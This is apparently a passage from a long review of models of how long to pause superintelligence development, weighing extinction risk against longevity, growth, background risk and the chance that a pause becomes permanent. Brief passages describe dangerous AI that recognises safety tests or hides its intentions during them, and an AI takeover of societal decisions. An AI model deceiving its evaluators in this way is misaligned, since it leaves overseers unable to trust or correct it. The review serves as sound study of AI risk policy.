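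The best length for a pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. Powerful but incomplete AI might raise that rate by helping people make biological weapons or start wars. If the rate doubled once AGI was available, the best pause starting from a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months. Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. With a discount rate of 1.5% and a death rate that had already fallen to 1/1,400, it would be about five years.

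#### Adding safety tests

Bostrom also models a case in which people don't know how dangerous their system is. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time safety work removes another fifth of the remaining risk. A system with a 40% risk, for example, has a 40% chance of failing the test.

By the first test, safety work has brought the average risk down to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. A single test can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but repeated failures soon show that a system is very dangerous.

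With testing, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In the version where AGI is available today, the average pause is 1.4 years if the system's starting risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

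Testing can shorten the wait. In a version of the model where safety work stays productive for longer, the best fixed pause is 6.3 years. Testing lets people launch systems earlier if they keep passing, so the average pause falls to 4.2 years and the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. These results assume that dangerous systems don't recognise the tests and, as Bostrom notes, that decision-makers are willing and able to act on what they learn.

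### What the calculation leaves out

#### Future people

The paper's strongest assumption is that people who might live later don't count. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this choice striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about the far future. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause" so that, if anyone objects that the conclusion is reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

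In the forum discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament". He thinks the view is worth studying separately because ethics may be too complicated to analyse all at once.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation but a less convincing one of the surgery analogy, which Bostrom calls the appropriate analogy without limiting it to people who share that moral view. A failed operation kills a patient who was going to die anyway, but a failed launch would also end a species that might have gone on for millions of years.

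A commenter on the forum objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the choice is now or never, a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life gives a higher life expectancy than a certain 40 years, even if failure means extinction. If people in 1800 had been offered such a gamble and cared only about their own life expectancy, they should have taken it, and almost certainly none of us would have been born.

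Giving future people even a little weight can justify a much longer delay. In the example with a 50% starting risk and 10% annual progress, if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. This would cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

#### What people want besides a long life

Another commenter replied that excluding distant generations may not misrepresent most people much, because they care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. But people now alive can also want things that a count of healthy years misses. Examples from the forum discussion include wanting one's children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world one understands.

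Bostrom answered that concern for children pulls against concern for parents, and that AI might explain a world that most people already find baffling. He said that the wish for the world to survive belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off. This concession is important because, if existing people want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates their wishes as well as depriving possible people of life. It should therefore count for more even on a view concerned only with people now alive.

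Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in these models. He expects they would be outraged by an offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030. He offers no survey to support this, and people dying of cancer might answer differently. But his own case shows that age alone doesn't determine a person's view. At 58, he has fewer years left than the average person, so by the timing rule he should be less patient than most, yet he opposes the rush and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65.

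Overriding such preferences for people's own good would be paternalism. Häggström doesn't oppose all paternalism, but a policy that offers long life at a 95% risk of killing everyone goes well beyond what he would accept.

#### Whether AI would stop ageing

The exact figure of 1,400 years matters little, although it looks like the most fragile part of the calculation. If a successful launch gave people a million years, the launch threshold at 10% progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. If treatments took ten years to reach people after a launch, the threshold would fall only to 18.5%.

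The result depends much more on whether AI ends ageing at all. If a launch extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 6.4%. The best wait would be about 11 years starting from a 20% risk and almost 20 years starting from a 50% risk. So even someone who thinks only of people now alive should accept a long delay if AI is likely to improve medicine but not end ageing.

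Other research might also defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most of them would still be alive. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion more than most of the factors he models in detail.

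The models also leave out failures worse than death. They count a failed launch as no further years of life, so a future in which people lived on in permanent misery would score higher than extinction.

Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy prescription. The models assume that one person can set the launch date, whereas real pauses can fail in many ways. In the working paper he calls it "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the forum version he says only that this is "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

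### Who agrees to the operation?

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent before operating. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers should obviously refuse, but they are given the choice. Häggström argues that AI companies may be about to risk eight billion lives without asking anyone.

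He also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from continuing to develop AI. Aaronson sets his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from many other dangers. This is far below most of the thresholds in the timing model. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, it would take about 31 years to reach 2%, and more than half of the people now alive would have died by then. People can set this number very differently, so someone has to decide whose number to use.

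The medical standard of consent is hard to apply to the whole world's population. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would amount to a ban, and would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people richer. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

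A commenter on the forum had made a similar complaint, that Bostrom's version of the surgery analogy left the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still help by setting out the trade-offs. He also expects the real decision about AI to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it more useful to ask how people should try to influence them.

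Analysing a choice is different from making it for someone, but consent is harder to set aside for superintelligence than for surgery, because everyone is subject to the same decision. A patient with ten years left and one with sixty could choose different dates for heart surgery, but they would have to share one date for superintelligence, and neither could opt out if they disagreed with it.

In a worldwide pause, some people who would gladly have taken the risk of launching would die waiting, and they would not have consented to that either. Häggström's majority requirement makes waiting the default until most people agree to launch. The best reason for that default is that a society that waits can usually still launch later, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. But a later launch would come too late for the people who die before it.

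## How much extinction risk economic growth can justify

A successful launch might make people far richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk such gains would be worth. In his simplest model, a planner acting for everyone decides how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. Switching the AI off ends both the growth and the danger.

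Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If *g* is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction and *T* the number of years the AI runs, consumption per person rises from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δ*T*). Death counts as zero, so the planner maximises

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*),

where *u*(*c*) is the utility, or well-being, that people get from consuming *c*. A little more running time adds growth worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) and puts everything people have, *u*(*c*), at risk with probability δ. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

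*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists estimate it from the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators use about that figure. Dividing it by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left gives $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. So an AI that brings 10% growth is worth running only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

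How long to run it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or *ū* + ln *c* when γ = 1,

where γ is the same measure of risk aversion as before and the constant *ū* makes a year of life worth six years of consumption today. The table gives the best plan if the yearly risk is 1%.

| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
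|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In every row, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With γ = 1 (log utility), this value rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people must become 55 times richer before the planner stops. With γ = 2, it rises linearly with consumption, and a 57% increase in consumption is enough. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner shouldn't run the AI under either γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the lesson is how sensitive the answer is to γ and the yearly risk.

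### Why unlimited wealth justifies so little risk

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. Infinite wealth would therefore raise utility by only a sixth, and someone offered a single gamble between infinite wealth and death should refuse if the chance of dying is above one in seven, or about 14%.

The acceptable risk falls by half in Jones's fuller model, where the planner either adopts AI permanently, accepting a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2% a year, which provides half the possible gain once the planner discounts the future. The planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 7.1% for immediate infinite wealth and 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, a difference of only 2.2 percentage points.

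Log utility has no upper limit, so infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing, which is consistent with his preference for γ above 1. Many economists share that preference.

A fixed ceiling on utility is also open to doubt. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) mentions Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. A thousand years ago, no fortune could have bought today's medicines and electronics. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, the highest acceptable risk in the single gamble would rise from 14% to 57%. Estimates of γ come from choices among existing goods, so we can't use them to determine whether AI would raise the ceiling.

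### Longer lives count for more than higher incomes

Jones next supposes that AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
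| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ = 2, longer lives without faster growth would justify an extinction risk of about 26%, compared with 4.9% for faster growth without longer lives. This is because an extra year of life is directly comparable to a year lost to extinction, whereas extra consumption matters less and less to people who already have plenty. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the 4.9% would roughly double.

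This is why Bostrom, who counted mainly years of life, found such high risks acceptable. An economist who expects AI to bring abundance but no major medical advances should be far more cautious.

Giving more weight to the distant future makes the planner more cautious if AI only makes people richer. With γ = 2, the extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when the discount rate is much lower. But if AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives.

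Part of that jump comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that the effect persists without this assumption. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. The acceptable risk still depends heavily on how much people value a larger population. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a forum post, assumes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is then 52% if every additional person counts equally, 36% if the value of population rises only with its logarithm, and 8% if it levels off faster still.

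### Launching later instead of never

The 91% comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever, so it is less of a reversal of Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* than it appears. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling, and that his calculations apply only after that point.

With γ = 2, 10% growth, doubled lifespans and a 20% risk of extinction, launching now is better than never launching, because the risk is below the 29% limit. But if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best plan is to wait about 13 years and launch at a risk of 5%, which raises expected welfare by 11%.

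Under the same assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If AI brings faster growth but not longer lives, 0.2 points is enough. Even a planner with nearly logarithmic utility, who would accept a 57% risk rather than give up AI for good, should wait a year if that lowers the risk by 1.1 points. These figures are upper limits on the reduction needed, because a riskier launch is worth less and so less is lost by postponing it. A high tolerance for risk in Jones's tables is therefore weak evidence against a pause, as long as the pause makes the launch safer and eventually ends.

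Houlden's extension of the simple model supports this. He lets consumption grow by 2% a year even when the AI is switched off. For an AI that brings 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, this cuts the optimal time to run it from 37 years to 15 when utility is nearly logarithmic. When γ = 2, the planner should never switch it on.

Houlden then adds a pause, during which the yearly risk of running the AI falls. Suppose the AI brings 30% growth, its yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by about a tenth for each year of the pause, γ is 2 and the discount rate is 2%. The best plan in the model is to pause for about 14 years and then run the AI for a little over six. The pause increases what AI adds to welfare by roughly 80%. He has since corrected a coding error that made some worthwhile pauses look useless, so the post's original table of best pauses is unreliable.

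In Houlden's model the risk falls automatically during a pause, but in reality somebody would have to pay for the safety research.

### Paying with money and paying with time

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and considers how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next twenty years, spending 5% of GDP every year could be justified, depending on how much the money reduces the risk.

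The coronavirus pandemic offers a rough comparison. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by restricting their own activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. This shows that people will give up this much in response to a risk smaller than the one many researchers see in AI. Jones does not suggest that Americans chose the right amount, and a pandemic is a poor model for AI in most other ways.

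Jones's full calculation allows for safety spending achieving little. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best share would still be 5.9%.

He also ran the calculation ten million times, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying how well spending reduces it. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of the runs, and the average across runs was 8.1% of GDP, even though he gave no weight to future generations. If people cared about one future generation as large as the present one, spending at least 1% was justified in 84% of the runs.

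In a third of the original runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or spending hardly reduces it. A risk of 0.1% is too low to justify any spending if the other figures are those of the main case. That share of runs reflects the ranges Jones picked more than how likely AI safety research is to work, which nobody has measured.

Delay can also reduce the risk, and this calculation helps to show how large a reduction should be to justify it. In the main case, spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. By the rough rates given above for γ = 2, the same reduction would justify a delay of about 20 months if AI only speeds up growth, and about six months if it also doubles lifespans. If spending can achieve that reduction without a longer delay, it may be the better choice. But some safety work, such as watching how a system behaves over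 several years, can't be hurried by spending more.

### A threshold of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner reach far stricter limits with similar economics. In Growiec and Prettner (2026), *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses a common nickname for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, they set out the possible futures as a series of forks. Transformative AI arrives with probability *p*₁ and takes over the main decisions in society with probability *p*₂. Its goals then conflict with human survival from the start with probability *p*₃. If they don't, they may still turn out to be harmful later, in a system that nobody can correct, with probability *p*₄. The total risk is

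*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, this comes to 19%. Later catastrophes include slow damage from rapid growth, such as pollution that the AI was never designed to count as a harm. The AI might also stop working after people have forgotten how to manage without it.

Growiec and Prettner assume that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, because human managers and officials would slow everything down. They compare a takeover that brings 30% growth with a world without one, where growth is 1.75%. With γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner should accept the takeover only under these conditions:

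- if extinction would come at once, its probability is below 0.28%;
- if extinction is certain to come eventually, it is at least 196 years away;
- if there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the chance of an uncorrectable AI causing extinction after 50 years is below 1.2%.

The planner should never accept a yearly danger that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. The results again depend heavily on γ. With log utility, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45% instead of 0.28%, and the planner would accept extinction that was certain to come in 42 years. With γ = 2, the highest acceptable chance is about one in 87,000.

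The limit is strict mostly because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. For an average American, subsistence would then be about a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the six that Jones derives from people's actual choices. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and nothing else changes, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. That is still below many estimates of the risk from AI, but 0.28% is a poor guide to how much risk people should accept.

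Their other main result is more robust. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction and be sure of the 30% growth. With Jones's value of life, the share would still be about 80%. This is the most that complete safety would be worth, though, and unlike Jones, they don't estimate how much safety a given amount of money could buy.

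### What the models take for granted

All these calculations use one representative person, but people with different incomes would choose differently. In Jones's simple model with γ = 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, someone with half the average consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%, while someone with twice the average would not want to run it at all. Jones therefore expects poor people to be more willing to take the risk, but this assumes that their incomes grow as fast as everyone else's. If the owners of AI keep most of the gains, poor people would face the same risk for a much smaller benefit, and a calculation based on the average person would overstate the value to them of running the AI.

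Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may be made by a few politicians and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks. The planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the 10% chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than these models allow, and so has more reason to delay.

The models also assume that the planner knows the probabilities. Unlike the adoption models in which society learns about the danger over time, they therefore leave out the value of waiting to learn more about the risk. With log utility, the best running time is 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and zero if it is 2%. A planner who thought the two equally likely, and had no way to find out which was correct, would run the AI for about seven and a half years. That is far too short if the risk is 1% and too long if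 it is 2%, so research that could tell the planner which is correct would be valuable.

The assumption that most favours delay is that the world without AI is safe. Suppose that world instead has a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which a successful launch would end. With γ = 2 and growth as AI's only other benefit, the highest acceptable risk from launching rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to reduce the launch risk by about 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.2.

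Growiec and Prettner reply that the background risk is probably much lower than this, and tiny compared with the danger from AI. They estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if natural disasters were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred. They also doubt that AI would necessarily reduce these other dangers, since it could design vaccines but could also help someone design a pathogen.

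## Delay that raises existential risk or cannot be undone

In Jones's model, a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year nearly doubled the launch risk a planner would accept. Background risk also limits how long a society should wait, even if it cares only about survival, because people who spend decades making AI safe may die in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic before they finish.

### The launch date with the best chance of survival

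Bostrom cites a minimalist model of this problem by Binder (2021). The risk *p* that a launch ends in catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. Until the launch, humanity also faces a background risk of extinction at a rate *h* per year, which a successful launch ends. If the launch comes after *T* years, the chance of surviving both dangers is

e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rT*)).

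A little more waiting raises the chance of a successful launch at the rate *rp*, but loses a share *h* of the chance 1 − *p* that people already have. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, *rp* = *h*(1 − *p*), which gives

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

The table uses a starting risk of 50% and 10% yearly safety progress.

| Background risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Chance of survival |
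|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |
| 2.5% | 19% | 9 years | 64% |

With the same starting risk and safety progress, the timing rule for people now alive gave a wait of only 9.4 years. The last row, which uses Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5%, shows why. For someone who cares only about their own life, death is as final as extinction, but humanity survives ordinary deaths because new people are born. Humanity can therefore wait 38 years if the background risk is 0.1%, although about 61% of the people now alive would die in that time at Bostrom's death rate.

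Background risk also shortens the very long delays that the value of the future seemed to justify. In a billion-year future with a launch risk that starts at 10%, adding a background risk of 0.1% a year cuts the best wait from 153 years to about 22.

The best wait depends just as much on how quickly safety improves. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is about 170 years with a background risk of 0.1%, and three months with a background risk of 1%. In the second case, the best option in the model is a launch with a nearly 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting is nearly as dangerous and does very little to reduce the launch risk.

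The model also assumes that a successful launch ends every other danger. If the launch only halved a background risk of 0.1%, and people wanted humanity to last as long as possible, the best wait would rise from 38 years to about 44.

A government that cares mainly about its own survival may count dangers that would not end humanity, such as losing a nuclear war. If it estimates these dangers at 1% a year, it will launch once the risk from launching falls to 8.7%, although humanity should wait until it falls to 0.9%. Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making a launch safe enough for such a government but not for everyone else. Within the model this worry seems overstated, because the government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 8.7%. The technique makes things worse only if people would have used the extra time for something else, such as negotiating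 an agreement.

### How dangerous is the wait?

Stephen McAleese compared the two kinds of risk for AI in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He took the background risk from Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which put the risk over a century at one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at one in 10,000 each for natural disasters and natural pandemics.

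Together they come to about 0.003% a year. By this estimate, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and even a delay of 1,000 years would add only about 3%. Even if McAleese's estimate of research progress were a hundred times too high, a year's delay would still remove more risk than it adds.

But Ord's larger estimates are for dangers that new technology may bring. His estimates for this century are one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and one in 50 for other man-made risks. If these risks are independent, they total about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% is roughly 0.09% a year, so the 38-year wait is a better guide than the 71-year one.

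These risks may come with particular inventions rather than evenly over time, in which case the order of the inventions matters. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk whenever people launch it, the other technologies carry 8%, and a safe AI would remove the danger from them. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving if AI came first and about 83% if it came last. To make up the difference, the extra time would have to cut the risk from AI from 10% to about 2%.

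That is a serious argument for haste, but McAleese points out that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research, which might cancel the benefit. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A society that delayed both AI and the tools for engineering pathogens could gain time for safety research without facing the other dangers first. But this approach would require a great deal of coordination and correctly judging which technologies are dangerous.

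Delay can also change the people who eventually make the decision. McAleese expects that a war between great powers, even one that humanity easily survived, would make cooperation on AI harder and reckless development more likely. But he also thinks genetic engineering might produce researchers better able to solve alignment. For a pause of a few years, the risk of a major war probably matters more, because genetically enhanced children would take decades to grow up.

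### When faster progress is safer

Binder's formula treats the background risk as fixed, but technology and wealth change it. If a dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops advancing remains exposed to it indefinitely. Much of the economic literature instead assumes that such a society is perfectly safe, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*.

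Suppose humanity needs 100 years of progress at today's pace to become safe, and faces a 0.2% risk of extinction each year until then. The total risk is about 18%. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the total risk would fall to 9.5%. Faster progress can therefore reduce the total risk even if it raises the yearly risk at first by bringing the most dangerous technologies sooner.

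Wealth may also help, because a society that is richer gets less from additional consumption and has a better future to protect. It should therefore be willing to give up more for safety. With the figures from Jones's model and γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption today and 13 once people are twice as rich. The yearly risk may rise as dangerous technology spreads and later fall as people pay to control it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises the argument from Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper that faster growth raises the risk each year but shortens the dangerous period.

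Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A society growing more slowly than that can become both richer and safer by speeding up.

The result changes if speed itself is dangerous, as it could be if new systems arrived faster than people could test them. In the example, if doubling the pace also doubled the yearly risk, the total risk would stay at 18%, and if it quadrupled the yearly risk, the total would rise to 33%. Speed also does not reduce a pure transition risk, and launching before the safety research is finished increases it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore analyse transition risk separately from state risk.

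The argument from wealth also works only if a society can choose safety. One critic in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries, however rich, may spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The objection seems right about the main danger from nuclear weapons, which very rich countries still maintain. It weakens the argument from wealth more than the argument about time, because progress could still bring protective technology sooner.

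The 2024 version of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* is about "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology equally. This is its most important limitation when applied to an AI pause, which would hold back one technology while vaccines, pathogen detection and other defences kept improving. The results are therefore a good argument against stopping progress in general but a much weaker one against pausing AI. The paper allows that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

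A pause that begins after AGI exists may be more dangerous, because nearly finished systems could help people make weapons or start wars, as Bostrom warned. If this raised the extinction risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best length for a pause would fall from 38 years to 17, given a starting risk of 50%.

### A pause that never ends

Humanity could also survive the delay but never launch the technology. Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk listed permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to its technological potential, as a kind of existential catastrophe. People might live comfortably for millions of years and still achieve only a small fraction of what they could have.

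A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's potential depends on superintelligence. But slower research by humans might still cure ageing or allow people to settle other star systems. If people can achieve most of their potential this way, the ban would be a long delay.

The ban would also have to be permanent. Background risk aside, a 1,000-year halt would shorten a billion-year future by only a millionth. For a sixty-year-old, a forty-year halt is probably as bad as a permanent one. The two sides can therefore mean very different things by a "permanent" pause.

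#### How much risk of permanence is acceptable

In the earlier example with a payoff of 100 for success and −300 for catastrophe, launching now was worth 20 and never launching was worth 0. If waiting brings a 25% chance of learning whether the technology is dangerous, waiting is worth 18 + 54 × 0.25 = 31.5. If there is also a probability *f* that the pause never ends, waiting is worth 31.5(1 − *f*). Waiting is then better than launching now as long as *f* is below 1 − 20/31.5, or about 36.5%.

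The highest acceptable *f* falls to about 15% if the chance of learning is only 10%, and rises to 72% if the society is certain to learn. A permanent pause might also be worse than never launching, for example because it left behind an oppressive system of enforcement. If that outcome counts as −50, the highest acceptable *f* falls from 36% to about 14%.

These limits apply only if launching now is better than never launching. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, launching now is not better, so the chance that a pause becomes permanent is not a reason to launch.

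If only the long-term future counts, the acceptable chance that a pause becomes permanent depends on how much the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe at launch. Assuming that never launching is worth almost nothing compared with success, a pause that cuts this risk from 50% to 10% is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below 44%. If it cuts the risk only from 10% to 8%, the limit is about 2%.

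The danger may also grow the longer people wait. If a paused society has a 1% chance each year of getting stuck permanently, this counts in Binder's formula as extra background risk. With a starting risk of 50%, adding this 1% to a background risk of 0.1% shortens the best wait from 38 years to about 16.

#### Why a pause might not end

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. One mistake would be to demand proof of safety before anyone resumes. A dangerous AI might hide its intentions during tests, so researchers may never be able to prove safety, and officials who would be blamed for a disaster have little reason to relax the standard. Carlsmith is most worried that international restraint will concentrate power. The two problems are related, because a body with the sole right to approve the next step can also refuse it indefinitely.

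Even people who want an eventual launch may have a very long wait in mind. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" could help the world make the transition safely. They would have to be born, grow up and do the research, so the plan would take decades even if everything went well.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) gives an economic reason why a pause might not end. AI progress depends on cheaper computing and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter" from which the industry would struggle to recover, with only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate existential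 risk now.

The first part of this is plausible. An industry that has borrowed heavily to build data centres could shrink quickly if governments stopped it from training new models, and investment might not recover for many years. But this shows only that a restart could be slow, not that it would never happen. If the cost of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 billion today would cost about $400 million in twenty years, which many companies could afford without an investment boom.

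Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace had argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that a stop is unlikely to last an extremely long time. Grace compares people who worry that it will to someone on fire who does not want to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If the technology is as good as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also questions why people today should sacrifice so much to keep the decision out of their successors' hands.

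Grace argues more convincingly that interest in AI would last than that people would be free to act on it. Future people might want AI but live under institutions that forbid it. But to block AI permanently, such institutions would have to hold in every capable country and in every generation. If a ban had a 10% chance of collapsing each decade, it would have a 65% chance of ending within a century and a 99.5% chance of ending within five centuries. MacAskill and Assadi thought that a political system might last indefinitely if AGI enforced it, but a regime that bans AGI could not use AGI to enforce the ban.

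A permanent ban seems considerably less likely than the 36% in the example. It is much easier to imagine a pause that lasts decades longer than its supporters wanted. Such a delay would matter a great deal to people now alive, and it would also matter for humanity's survival if background risk is high.

Supporters can also design a pause so that restarting is easier. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which one company stops training but keeps its staff, moving them to alignment work and products. The company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to stop. This would preserve the team and much of the revenue, which answers part of wolajacy's worry, but it would do little for chipmakers if every company paused at once.

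### What happened to earlier pauses

Earlier halts in other fields ended in very different ways.

| Case | How long it lasted | Why it ended or persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | About seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists agreed on containment rules |
| US pause in funding gain-of-function research | Just over three years, from October 2014 to December 2017 | The government introduced a review process |
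| Slowdown of US nuclear power | 34 years without approval for a new reactor, from 1978 to 2012 | High costs, weak demand and public opposition |

The recombinant DNA moratorium began when biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to voluntarily postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. At the Asilomar conference in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

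Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen to see how it might become more dangerous. After a series of laboratory accidents, the US government stopped funding new work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. It resumed funding once it had a process for reviewing proposals, although scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of the most dangerous work.

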